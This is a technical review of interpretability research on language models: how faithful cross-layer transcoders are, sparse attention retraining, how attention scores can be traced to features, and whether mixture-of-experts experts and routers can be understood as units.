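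| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers therefore group similar latents by hand, because none of the automatic methods that Ameisen and colleagues tried was good enough. The simplified graph depends partly on a person's judgement about which latents belong together.

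The graph for "36+59=" in Haiku has separate paths for the last digit and for the rough size of the sum. Reversing the latents for a number ending in 6 made the last-digit path collapse, while the size path remained mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. So the paths are at least partly separate in the real network. Reversing the latents for a number ending in 9 gave 91, which is harder to explain.

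Adding the errors back guarantees that the graph reproduces the network's answer on its own prompt, so this match isn't evidence of faithfulness. Without this correction, the largest CLT for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on about 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues also deleted latents from the original network and compared the effects on other latents with the influence the graphs predicted, finding a rank correlation of 0.72.

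Long paths are less reliable than short ones. Changing the activations had similar effects in the CLT version and the original network one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over later layers. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse.

Other groups have since adopted the method. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce a set of replications and extensions by researchers at five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI.

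### What the graph leaves out

Error nodes have no incoming edges, so causes cannot be traced back past them. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware, scrambling the spelling of the request. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

The graph also takes the attention patterns as given. When Haiku answers "B" to a multiple-choice question, the graph shows that information came from option B but omits the interesting part, which is why the model attended to that option.

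By default, the graph also leaves out inactive latents, even those whose inactivity affects the output. For example, the names of well-known people suppress Haiku's "can't answer" latents, which helps explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan.

### Why each prompt needs its own graph

The dot product between A's output and B's encoder is the same for every prompt, so in principle one graph of these weights could describe the whole CLT. In practice, the interference weights described at the start make this difficult, because millions of latents share the residual stream, and two that never fire together can still have a large weight between them.

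To filter out such weights, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each weight $V_{st}$ by the source's average activation when the target is active:

$$V_{st}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}.$$

A pair of latents that never fire together now gets zero, even when the reason is that one always suppresses the other. Restricting the graph to a narrow subject worked better. Most connections among the latents active on two-digit addition made sense.

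Graphs for single prompts are also hard to combine into a circuit for a task. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no latent was active on all twelve. The latents for these prompts seemed to be more specific in larger CLTs.

A circuit averaged over many prompts, like those of Marks and colleagues, can merge separate mechanisms. In one group of texts that they collected automatically, Pythia-70m continued number sequences in two ways. Some latents handled counting in general, and others detected repeated patterns such as "A3 … A". A circuit averaged over the group includes both mechanisms, even if a particular prompt uses only one.

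### Do cross-layer transcoders skip steps?

Recent work has improved the scores of CLTs. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained them on Qwen3-8B-Base, keeping the 360 strongest latents per token across all 36 layers instead of 10 in each layer. On 100 prompts, the replacement score rose from 0.577 to 0.617 and completeness from 0.894 to 0.902, though 27% of the variance remained unexplained. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library, reaches a replacement score of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on two smaller models.

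But these scores measure how much influence passes through latents instead of errors. They don't show that the original network computes its output the same way, and the strongest evidence against CLTs is a case where the two computations differ. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at ICML in 2026, studies a small network whose true circuit is known. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two inputs is true. Its first layer computes the XORs, and its second layer combines them.

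The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without using any latents in the second layer. Its first-layer latents acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly into the second layer's output. The CLT therefore omits the second layer's step, even though deleting that layer's only neuron would break the real network. Per-layer transcoders found both steps.

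The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut because it depends on the length of the single vector formed by joining all of a latent's decoder vectors end to end. Two decoder vectors of length 1 in different layers therefore count as √2, or about 1.41, if they belong to one latent, and as 2 if they belong to two equally active latents. With top-k selection, a latent can write to more layers and still take only one of the k places.

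Zhuo and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their CLT used on average 13.8 latents in layer 3, which is easy to reconstruct, and only 0.9 in the last layer. They give the same explanation, that early latents can write to later layers with little extra penalty. Some of the improvement in their scores may therefore come from shortcuts.

Evidence from real language models is weaker, because nobody knows their true circuits. When Gemma 2 2B completes a phrase in a standard software licence with "sell", per-layer transcoders show latents for present-tense verbs, and these latents also work on other texts. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has no matching latents, and its graph suggests that the model memorised the licence, though either account could be wrong.

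Other comparisons don't clearly favour CLTs. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that CLTs and per-layer transcoders performed similarly in an image model, and that both performed worse when replacing every layer for all parts of the image. On their small language model, Bushnaq and colleagues found that weight components gave a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than either kind of transcoder. Part of this advantage may come from training the components on the model's final predictions, while the transcoders learned to match each layer's output.

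Bushnaq and colleagues also describe a way to check whether transcoders faithfully replace a network's blocks. Researchers can replace one block at a time, replace all the blocks but give each transcoder the original activations, or replace all the blocks and let errors from earlier transcoders reach later ones. If the replacement is faithful, it should perform about equally well in all three cases.

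### Training the connections to be sparse

Farnik and colleagues kept the original feed-forward block and changed the dictionaries on either side of it. They trained one SAE on the block's input and another on its output, with $k=32$ active latents each, to minimise

$$\text{input error}+\text{output error}+\frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}|J_{ij}|,\qquad J_{ij}=\frac{\partial\,(\text{output latent } i)}{\partial\,(\text{input latent } j)}.$$

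The Jacobian $J$ has an entry for every possible edge. With 32,000 latents on each side, it has about a billion entries per token, but only the 32 × 32 = 1,024 between active latents can be nonzero. Training the pair of SAEs takes about twice as long as training one ordinary SAE.

The last term favours dictionaries whose latents line up with the computation. If two output latents each depend on a different input latent with a slope of 1, the absolute slopes add up to 2. If the output latents are instead rotated by 45 degrees, each depends on both input latents with an absolute slope of 0.71, and the total is 2.83.

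In Pythia-410m, this training produced far fewer large slopes than ordinary SAE training. The latents were about as interpretable as those of ordinary SAEs, and replacing the activations with their reconstructions harmed predictions only slightly more. The slopes between active latents are rarely exactly zero, though, so the number of edges depends on the cutoff researchers choose.

The method also passed a control that many interpretability scores fail, which is comparing the trained network with a copy that has random weights. The slopes were sparser in the trained network, and the extra training term helped more there, so the sparse connections partly reflect something the network learned.

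A slope describes only the effect of a small change. To test a larger one, Farnik and colleagues subtracted 1 from input latents, whose typical value was 2.5. The slope almost exactly predicted the size of the change in the output latent for 97.7% of pairs. Since most slopes are close to zero, the output latent probably barely changed in many of these pairs. The test is therefore good evidence that a near-zero slope means little or no effect, but weaker evidence that large slopes are accurate.

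The method has so far worked on only one feed-forward block at a time. It can show which input latents produce an output latent within that block, but not how a feature passes through the rest of the network or how attention moves it between tokens.

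## Does sparse attention make information flow easier to trace?

Retraining a model to use few attention edges makes it easier to see how information moves between its tokens, and reduces its accuracy only slightly. But the retraining changes the model a great deal, so the paths researchers find may not be the ones the original model used.

Attribution graphs showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku got the answer "B" from option B, but not why it attended to that option. Researchers have tried to fill this gap by explaining attention in ordinary models and by retraining models to have sparser attention, which leaves less to explain.

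### Sparse attention built for speed

Most sparse attention exists to save computation. In an ordinary head, each token attends to all earlier tokens, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. The simplest remedy is a fixed window, which limits each token to the most recent tokens, such as the last 100. Information can still move between tokens that aren't directly connected by passing through intermediate tokens from layer to layer, so after 12 layers it may have come from 1,200 tokens back.

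The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 chooses edges by content. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a small "lightning indexer" that scores each earlier token $s$ for the current token $t$:

$$I_{t,s}=\sum_j w_{t,j}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(q_{t,j}\cdot k_s).$$

The sum is over the indexer's own heads. The main attention then uses only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores (*IndexCache*, 2026). The developers first trained the indexer to imitate the model's full attention, then trained the whole model with token selection turned on.

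This does little for interpretability. Researchers mostly study prompts much shorter than 2,048 tokens, and the selection removes nothing from prompts up to that length. On a text of 100,000 tokens, it removes about 98% of the last token's edges, but each head can still spread its attention over 2,048 positions. *AttentionIndex* (2026) points out that the indexer's queries and keys are separate from those of the main attention, so the indexer also needs its own explanation. According to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4*, the successor model's indexer picks compressed blocks instead of single tokens. An edge then leads to a blend of neighbouring tokens, which makes it harder to tell where the information came from.

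### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers disagree about whether attention weights explain a prediction. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found that the weights in older, recurrent networks agreed only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could give the same prediction. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) replied that swapping the weights by hand ignores the part of the network that computes them, and that some of the tasks hardly needed attention.

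In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) replaced softmax with functions that output exact zeros, but could not find a small set of words responsible for each prediction. Attention reads internal vectors, each of which already mixes information from many words. They measured this mixing on a scale from 0 (one word determines the vector) to 1 (all words matter equally). On film reviews, a small transformer averaged 0.76 with softmax and 0.72 with sparse attention. As attention became sparser, its weights agreed even less with the importance of the input words. Meister and colleagues suspect that the information spread to other vectors. They studied small text classifiers, but any transformer could have the same problem, because attention weights show which positions a head reads but not where the information stored there came from.

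### A gate on every edge

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from a finished model and give every attention edge an on-or-off gate. For the query $q_i$ of one token and the key $k_j$ of another, the gate $A_{ij}$ is 1 with probability $\sigma(q_i\cdot k_j)$ and 0 otherwise, where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. The head's output is

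$$\text{output}_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\;\mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d}\right)v_j ,$$

where $v_j$ is the value and $d$ the number of entries in a key. The gates use the queries and keys the model already has, so training can start from its existing weights.

The penalty is the expected number of open gates. If a token has three possible edges with products of 2, 0 and −4, the gates open with probabilities of 88%, 50% and 2%, and the expected number is 1.40. Training minimises the total over all layers $l$ while keeping the prediction loss, $CE$, at or below a target $\tau$:

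$$\min_\theta \sum_l \mathbb{E}\,|A_l|\quad\text{subject to}\quad CE\le\tau .$$

In practice, it works with

$$\max_{\lambda>0}\,\min_\theta\Big[\sum_l \mathbb{E}\,|A_l|+\lambda\,(CE-\tau)\Big].$$

$\lambda$ grows when the loss is above the target, which shifts training toward better predictions, and shrinks when the loss is below it, so training closes more gates. Nobody has to decide how many edges each head gets, and a head can use several on one text and none on another. With top-k attention, a head has to read k tokens even if none of them is useful.

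The revised version of the study covers GPT-2, on texts of 64 tokens, and OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on texts of 512 tokens. The target loss was 3.50 for GPT-2, compared with 3.48 for the original model, and 2.29 for OLMo, compared with 2.25. These differences mean that the typical probability of the right token fell by only about 2% for GPT-2 and 4% for OLMo. OLMo also kept most of its performance on standard benchmarks. Training on a single GPU took 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 for OLMo, so this kind of sparsity takes much less compute than the weight sparsity of Gao and colleagues.

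### How many edges are left?

Only 0.22% of attention edges were active in the sparse GPT-2 and 0.44% in the sparse OLMo. The paper doesn't state whether the total includes edges from later tokens, which these models never allow. For a 64-token text, 0.22% is about 4.6 edges per head if the total includes only the 2,080 allowed edges, or 9.0 if it includes the full 64 × 64 grid. Either way, the average head has far less than one active edge per token.

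A preliminary test on Llama 3.2 1B, with texts of up to 8,192 tokens, left about 0.4% of edges active. The sparse model found hidden information in long texts about as well as a dense one. Its accuracies on two tasks were 0.919 and 0.922, and the dense model's were 0.918 and 0.925. The following table counts only allowed edges and assumes texts of the full length. Including disallowed edges would roughly double the numbers in the last two columns.

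| Model | Tokens in the text | Active edges | Edges per head | Edges per head and token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64 | 0.22% | 4.6 | 0.07 |
| OLMo-7B | 512 | 0.44% | 578 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8,192 | 0.4% | 134,000 | 16 |

Although the percentages are similar, OLMo has far more edges left to explain. Each token receives about 10 edges in total across GPT-2's 144 heads, but still receives more than 1,100 across OLMo's 1,024 heads.

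Some of the missing edges probably did little. In the original GPT-2, later layers direct much of their attention to the first token of the text, which often serves as an attention sink. In the sparse version, this attention practically disappears from layer 5 onward. Gating values or outputs instead of individual edges can have a similar effect. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) cites a method that does this to make training more stable, and it cut attention to the first token from 47% to under 5%.

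Retraining removed some attention that the original models had relied on. In the first version of the study, which used GPT-2 and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the researchers also kept only the strongest edges of the dense models without retraining them. Predictions became much worse, even with more edges than the sparse models had. Retraining must therefore have changed how the models use attention, as well as removing edges they didn't need.

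### Fewer heads and far fewer edges

Draye and colleagues then tested whether the sparse models had smaller circuits. In one example, the model receives a string of letters, then most of the same string again, and must predict the next letter. The circuit had 9 heads in the sparse GPT-2 and 61 in the original. The 9 heads also had cleaner patterns, with each token attending to a single position a fixed distance back.

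The other tasks included IOI, completing a function's documentation, and choosing a plausible end year after "The demonstrations lasted from the year 1363 to 13". The researchers ranked the heads by importance and counted how many they had to keep to preserve 90% of the model's preference for the right answer, then did the same for individual edges. Depending on the task and model, the sparse circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges.

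As with weight-sparse networks, part of the reduction in edges comes from how edges are counted. On a 20-token prompt, an ordinary head has 210 edges, though the 90% cutoff leaves out the weakest, while a sparse head might have two. The number of heads is a fairer comparison. It also falls, but by much less, and where the reduction is smallest, about 70% of the heads remain.

The circuits seem fairly stable, because the sparse models generally still needed fewer heads and edges even with one ranking for all prompts of a task. But in the first version, they needed 50 to 100 times fewer edges for single prompts and only 20 to 50 times fewer for a whole task, so some of the edges that matter probably change from prompt to prompt. These tests also measure only whether a circuit is sufficient, not whether removing it would leave other tasks intact. The component circuits of Li and Subramani failed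 that second test.

### Why a head looks where it does

A short list of edges still doesn't explain why those edges are active. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address this question in an unmodified model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their method relies on the fact that queries and keys both depend linearly on the residual stream. Suppose an SAE describes the stream at the query token as a sum of directions $d_m$ with strengths $a_m$, and at the key token as a sum of directions $d_n$ with strengths $b_n$. The head's score before the softmax is then

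$$\sum_{m,n} a_m b_n\, d_m^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, d_n$$

plus terms for the SAE's constants and errors, where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the matrices that produce queries and keys. If two latents have strengths of 2 and 3 and their directions give a product of 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. With 100 active latents on each token, a single edge has 10,000 such pairs, and researchers look at the largest.

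For the multiple-choice question, the method explains why the heads that carry "B" to the answer attend to option B, which earlier attribution graphs left out. They attend there largely because latents for "correct answer" are active at that option.

In another example, the researchers asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and others when they don't. Replacing a "yellow" latent with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear sign of this. The same heads also seem to help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

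The method explains attention scores better than it explains attention patterns. Softmax normalizes scores across tokens, so a head may attend strongly to one token because the others have low scores. Researchers still have to look for such cases by hand. Heads can also compensate for one another. To change a prediction in one example, the researchers had to alter roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. When they froze the attention of the other heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many.

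It is also hard to find which heads connect two latents several layers apart. In GPT-2, information can pass through any of 12 heads in each layer or skip them all, so there are 13³ = 2,197 routes through three layers. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by describing the residual stream with an SAE at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one attention layer. But the steps through feed-forward blocks, which are linear with transcoders, are then nonlinear and may be specific to one prompt.

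Other researchers break queries and keys into simpler parts without SAEs. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, and Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, look for a few directions that make a head attend to a token. But explaining attention is not yet a routine part of circuit tracing. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies attribution graphs to an image generator, holds attention fixed and leaves its causes to future work.

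Sparse attention makes this kind of analysis much easier. Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on the sparse and original versions of GPT-2 and drew ten attribution graphs. They measured which heads and token pairs carried each edge between latents. To account for 90% of an edge, they needed on average 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model. They could also skip every pair with a closed gate, which cut the time to compute a graph from several hours to several minutes.

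On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80% of the connection from latents for "large" to the answer "small", while the original model needed more than forty. All five heads read from the position of "large" and write to the last token. However, their keys at that position also depend on latents for "opposite" two tokens earlier, so the position already holds information from elsewhere in the sentence, as Meister and colleagues would expect. This agrees with an experiment by Kamath and colleagues on a similar French prompt, in which suppressing latents for "opposite" made Haiku predict synonyms of "small".

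The gates are also easier to explain because whether a gate opens depends on only one query and one key. Splitting their product into pairs of latents therefore explains the gate without considering competition from other tokens.

### What a closed edge can still do

Tokens with closed gates can still reduce how much an open edge carries. The formula applies the gate after the softmax, so a closed gate blocks a token's value but leaves its score in the softmax's denominator. This is an inference from the formula, and how much it matters in the trained models is an open question.

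The effect could be large. A key in GPT-2 has 64 entries, so the softmax divides each product by 8. Suppose one edge has a product of 8, which opens its gate 99.97% of the time, and all the others have products of −8, which open theirs 0.03% of the time. With 9 closed edges, the open one gets

$$\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1}+9e^{-1}}=45\%$$

of the attention. With 63 closed edges, it gets 10%. In both cases the rest of the attention is lost. A diagram would show the same single edge, but its signal is more than four times as strong in the shorter text.

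A head could therefore pass on information about tokens whose edges are closed, such as how many there are. The effect would vanish if closed edges had much lower products, but the penalty does little to lower them during training, because a gate that opens 0.03% of the time already adds almost nothing to the penalty. DeepSeek's method avoids this by applying the softmax only to the selected tokens, as the formulas in *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) show. Researchers could test the gated models by leaving closed edges out of the softmax and checking whether the predictions change.

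### A new algorithm or the old one?

Draye and colleagues don't claim that their sparse models preserve the original circuits. On IOI and the task with years, the sparse and original versions of GPT-2 shared about 40% to 50% of their most important heads. But only about 5% to 10% of a sparse head's edges were among the strongest edges of the same head in the original, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads. A circuit in the sparse model is therefore only a hypothesis about the original, and researchers would have to test it there.

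Retraining also gives a model plenty of opportunity to learn a new method, since every weight could change and the training settings for GPT-2 imply at least 20 billion tokens of text. Draye and colleagues illustrate how much the penalty can matter with two small transformers that add two-digit numbers. Both get the sums right, but the one trained without a penalty spreads information across all positions. In the one trained with a penalty, each digit of the answer first attends to the digits it depends on, and the next layer attends to carry information only when there is a carry. If developers deployed the sparse model itself, its differences from the original wouldn't matter, because the circuits would belong to the model in use.

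Some of the computation may also have moved into the feed-forward blocks. The penalty applies to attention edges but not to feed-forward computation, and the training adjusted feed-forward weights in both GPT-2 and OLMo. Feed-forward blocks can't move information between tokens, but they can combine several pieces of information before an edge carries them and separate them afterwards. Each edge in GPT-2 carries a vector of 64 numbers, so a few edges could carry information that would otherwise be spread across many.

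The circuit tests would probably miss such a change. The abstract of the study's first version mentions fewer feed-forward blocks as well as fewer heads, but the circuit experiments it describes score only attention heads and the edges between them. The closest thing to a check is the cross-layer transcoders' replacement scores, which were above 80% on both versions of GPT-2. If the sparse model's feed-forward blocks had become far more complicated, its transcoder would probably have done worse. But similar scores don't rule out a moderate shift, especially if the two transcoders need different numbers of latents. A more direct test would be to freeze the feed-forward weights during retraining and measure how many attention edges the model needs to reach the same loss.

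## Are the experts in a mixture-of-experts model understandable units?

Experts are only partly understandable as units. Many have a role that can be described in one sentence, and their neurons may have fewer meanings than neurons in ordinary networks. But an expert often has several unrelated roles, and plain-English descriptions only roughly predict which tokens it will receive.

Researchers make three claims about experts that are easy to confuse:

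- The neurons inside experts are less polysemantic than those in dense feed-forward blocks.
- A whole expert has a job that a person can describe.
- A person can understand why the router sends a token to one expert and not another.

### How a router chooses

The router in each layer is a matrix $R$ with one row per expert. An expert's score is the dot product of its row with the token's hidden state $h$. The $k$ experts with the highest scores form the set $T$, and the layer's output is a weighted sum of their outputs $E_i(h)$:

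$$s=Rh,\qquad g_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j\in T}e^{s_j}}\;\text{ for } i\in T,\qquad y=\sum_{i\in T}g_i\,E_i(h).$$

Some models calculate the weights $g_i$ slightly differently, but the scores are nearly always a linear function of the hidden state.

Take a layer with four experts that uses two per token, and a token with the hidden state (2, 1):

| Expert | Row of $R$ | Score | Softmax share | Weight $g$ |
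|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | 24% | 0.27 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 9% | 0 |
| C | (−1, 1) | −1 | 1% | 0 |
| D | (1, 1) | 3 | 66% | 0.73 |

Only A and D run. If A outputs (0, 2) and D outputs (1, 0), the layer adds 0.27 × (0, 2) + 0.73 × (1, 0), or (0.73, 0.54), to the residual stream.

Without further pressure, training tends to send most tokens to a few experts and leave the rest unused. Many developers therefore add a load-balancing penalty,

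$$\alpha N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_iP_i,$$

where $N$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ the fraction of tokens that go to expert $i$, $P_i$ its average softmax share, and $\alpha$ a small number such as 0.01. With four experts and one expert per token, perfectly even use gives a penalty of $\alpha$. If every token goes to one expert with an average share of 70%, the penalty is $2.8\alpha$. The penalty takes no account of what the tokens are about, so an expert may receive some tokens mainly because it would otherwise have too few.

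### Less superposition in toy models

Elhage and colleagues predicted in 2022 that MoE models would have less superposition. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) tested this with small networks that compress and reconstruct a list of known features. A dense network had 20 dimensions for 100 equally important features, and the MoE versions divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts.

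The dense network stored the most features per dimension, and models with more experts stored fewer. Features routed to different experts never share a dimension, so a feature can interfere only with others routed to the same expert.

But the experts were cleaner partly because they stored fewer features. The dense network rebuilt its inputs more accurately at every level of feature sparsity, although the gap narrowed with more experts. In 100 larger toy models with ten experts each, 461 of the 1,000 experts still had no feature free of superposition. When each expert started training with certain features already assigned to it, the number fell to 335.

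Chaudhari and colleagues also describe an extreme design that eliminates superposition by giving every possible combination of active features its own expert. With 100 features, of which at most five are active, this takes about 75 million experts. The experts are simple only because the router does the hard part, which is identifying the exact combination of active features.

Chaudhari and colleagues call features monosemantic if they don't interfere with one another, even if each is spread over several neurons. These results therefore concern directions, and they don't show whether single neurons in real language models come closer to representing one feature each.

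### One neuron per concept

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, compared six MoE models with six dense ones. They used 58 concepts, including parts of speech, superscripts in LaTeX (a typesetting language) and function calls in code. For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of it. They then ranked the neurons in every expert, or in every dense feed-forward block, by

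$$\bigl|\,\text{mean activation on examples}-\text{mean activation on other tokens}\,\bigr|,$$

and trained a simple classifier on the top 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64 neurons. If one neuron does as well as 64, the concept isn't spread over many neurons.

In the MoE models, a single neuron was often enough for a nearly perfect score. The dense models did much worse with one neuron and caught up somewhat with more neurons. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, beat the dense OLMo-7B, which uses seven times as many. Scores also improved as routing became sparser. Mixtral, which uses 2 of its 8 experts, did worse than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128. But these two models also differ in other ways, including the size of their experts, which have 14,336 neurons each in Mixtral and 768 in Qwen3.

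A high score shows that a neuron detects the concept, but not that it detects only that concept. All the test tokens for LaTeX concepts come from scientific papers, so a neuron for superscripts that also fires on recipes could still score high.

The design also favours the MoE models because Herbst and colleagues test an expert only on tokens that the router sends to it. Suppose an expert receives 250 of 2,500 superscripts and 50 of 2,500 other tokens. If one of its neurons fires on 240 of the 250 superscripts and 10 of the 50 other tokens, the neuron's F1 score is 0.96. Across all 5,000 tokens, the neuron fires on fewer than 10% of the superscripts, and its F1 score is 0.17. The filtering can also make the task easier. In this example, labelling every token the expert receives as a superscript would score 0.91.

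The filtering is reasonable because an expert's neurons never run on tokens routed to other experts. Their activity in the working model may really be that clean. But the router would then be partly responsible, and a fairer comparison would test neurons in dense models on similarly narrow selections of tokens.

The other advantage comes from using each model's best result for each concept. That result comes from the best layer in a dense model and from the best expert across all layers in an MoE model. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts to choose from, while the dense Qwen3-4B has 36 layers. The paper describes only a split into training and test tokens, so the same test tokens were apparently used both to choose the best layer or expert and to score it.

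This can inflate scores a great deal. A quarter of the tokens are used for testing, which leaves 1,250 for each dense layer but an average of only 78 for each Qwen3 expert. If every classifier were right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the best of 36 dense layers would appear to be right about 82% of the time, and the best of 6,144 experts about 95%. Real classifiers vary in quality, so these figures don't estimate the bias in the study. But models with sparser routing usually have more experts and fewer test tokens for each, so luck could also account for part of the trend with sparsity.

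Other studies support this. *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (2026) applies a similar method to concepts related to personalising a model's answers, and also finds the MoE neurons cleaner. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) provides more independent support. It compares a five-layer MoE model with a similar dense one, using a form of sparse dictionary that covers both, and finds that the MoE model learned fewer but more specific features.

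### Giving experts a job description

Herbst and colleagues also labelled whole experts. For each expert, they found the passages where its weighted output $g_i\lVert E_i(h)\rVert$ was largest. They gave Gemini 3 Flash 20 of these passages, along with the words the expert made more likely, and had it write a one-sentence label. To test the label, they had Gemini use it to separate ten new passages where the expert was highly active from ten where other experts were. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8. For example, one expert in the last layer of OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX formulas, and its label scored a perfect 1.

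To check the labels further, they chose 30 OLMoE experts and wrote 20 prompts for each from its label alone. Each prompt has a word that should activate the expert and a target word that the expert should then promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, the second "the" should activate an expert that promotes "room". In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the target word. On prompts written for other experts, it was inactive 80% of the time.

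These numbers are less impressive than they look. OLMoE uses 8 of 64 experts per token, so any active expert that makes the target word more likely is automatically among the top eight. The average expert is inactive 87.5% of the time, so 80% on the control prompts is unremarkable. The useful result is that prompts based only on a label usually activated the right expert. Herbst and colleagues estimated each expert's contribution to the output instead of removing the expert, so this test doesn't show that the expert is necessary for the job.

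One failed label described an expert as completing abbreviations, because 11 of the 20 passages contained "i.e.". The expert also completed words such as "jungle" and "Answers", file paths and web addresses, so the label matched only 30% of the passages where the expert was active. A label based on the passages where an expert is most active can miss its other uses, as labels based on neurons' strongest activations did in SoLU networks.

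Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, found stronger evidence for describable jobs by looking at what experts write. They trained a sparse autoencoder with about a million latents on the output of an MoE layer. Since that output is a weighted sum, they could divide an active latent's value exactly among the experts:

$$f=\sum_{j\in T} g_j\,(w\cdot u_j)+b,$$

where $w$ is the latent's encoder direction, $u_j$ the output of expert $j$, and $b$ a constant.

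In layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the top expert supplied on average 51% of the positive contributions to an active latent, although the largest router weight averaged 23%. Zhuo and colleagues then listed the latents to which each expert was a main contributor. For one expert, 87% of a sample of these latents were about Java programming, compared with 2% of latents from the other experts. The figures were 78% and 2% for a geometry expert, and 59% and 7% for an arithmetic and polynomials expert.

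These are hand-picked examples, and another expert in the same layer covers both algorithms and physical fitness. The method also describes only the features an expert dominates, which may be a small part of what it does. Most of the tokens the router sends to the algorithms-and-fitness expert are words such as "the", "and" and "of".

### Bruises, brand names and diodes

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) studied the inputs to experts instead of their outputs. They argue that experts specialise in collections of unrelated narrow topics, a pattern they call superposed specialisation. For example, one expert in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, receives words for injuries such as "bruised", program code and scientific notation, the endings of brand names, and words for electronic components such as diodes.

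They give two reasons to expect this. Topics that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering, much as features in superposition share dimensions. The load-balancing penalty can also mix topics within an expert. If a training batch is mostly medical text, the penalty still spreads its tokens over all the experts, so no single expert can handle all the medical text.

To test the idea, Lasy and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream to find the latents that best predict each expert. They started from the margin by which an expert is chosen,

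$$m_i=s_i-\tau_i,$$

where $\tau_i$ is the $k$-th highest score among the other experts. In the example with four experts, A has a margin of 2 − 1 = 1 and B has a margin of 1 − 2 = −1. The researchers estimated how much each latent adds to the margin and favoured latents that add more when the router chooses the expert than when it doesn't.

They took the top 20 latents for each expert and sorted their written descriptions into about 50 clusters by topic. If an expert had one coherent domain, its 20 latents should all fall into one cluster. If the latents were random and the clusters equally large, they would fall into

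$$50\left(1-\left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right)\approx 16.6$$

clusters on average. The actual averages were 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE. Experts are therefore more coherent than random collections, but far from having a single topic.

The experts may be slightly more or less coherent than these numbers indicate. A broad domain such as medicine could reasonably cover several of the 50 clusters, so predicting exactly one per expert is too strict. The method also assigns each latent to at most one expert, which can break up related groups. However, if the clusters are unequal in size, the chance level would be below 16.6 and closer to the observed values.

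### How well do the descriptions predict routing?

RouterInterp combines up to 45 latents per expert into one written description. A language model then uses the description to judge whether the expert is active in each of 100 new passages, 15 of which contain tokens routed to the expert. The table gives average F1 scores, including those for labels made with Herbst and colleagues' method.

| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
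|---|---|---|
| Always answering "active" | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Lists of tokens that often go to the expert | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Labels from the method of Herbst and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The labels score far below the 0.8 that Herbst and colleagues reported, mainly because the tests differ. Herbst and colleagues used equal numbers of active and inactive passages, so always answering "active" would score 0.67. They also took the active passages from those that activated the expert most strongly, and their scorer accepted looser matches. Lasy and colleagues chose a mix of active and inactive passages closer to the share of tokens an expert receives in practice.

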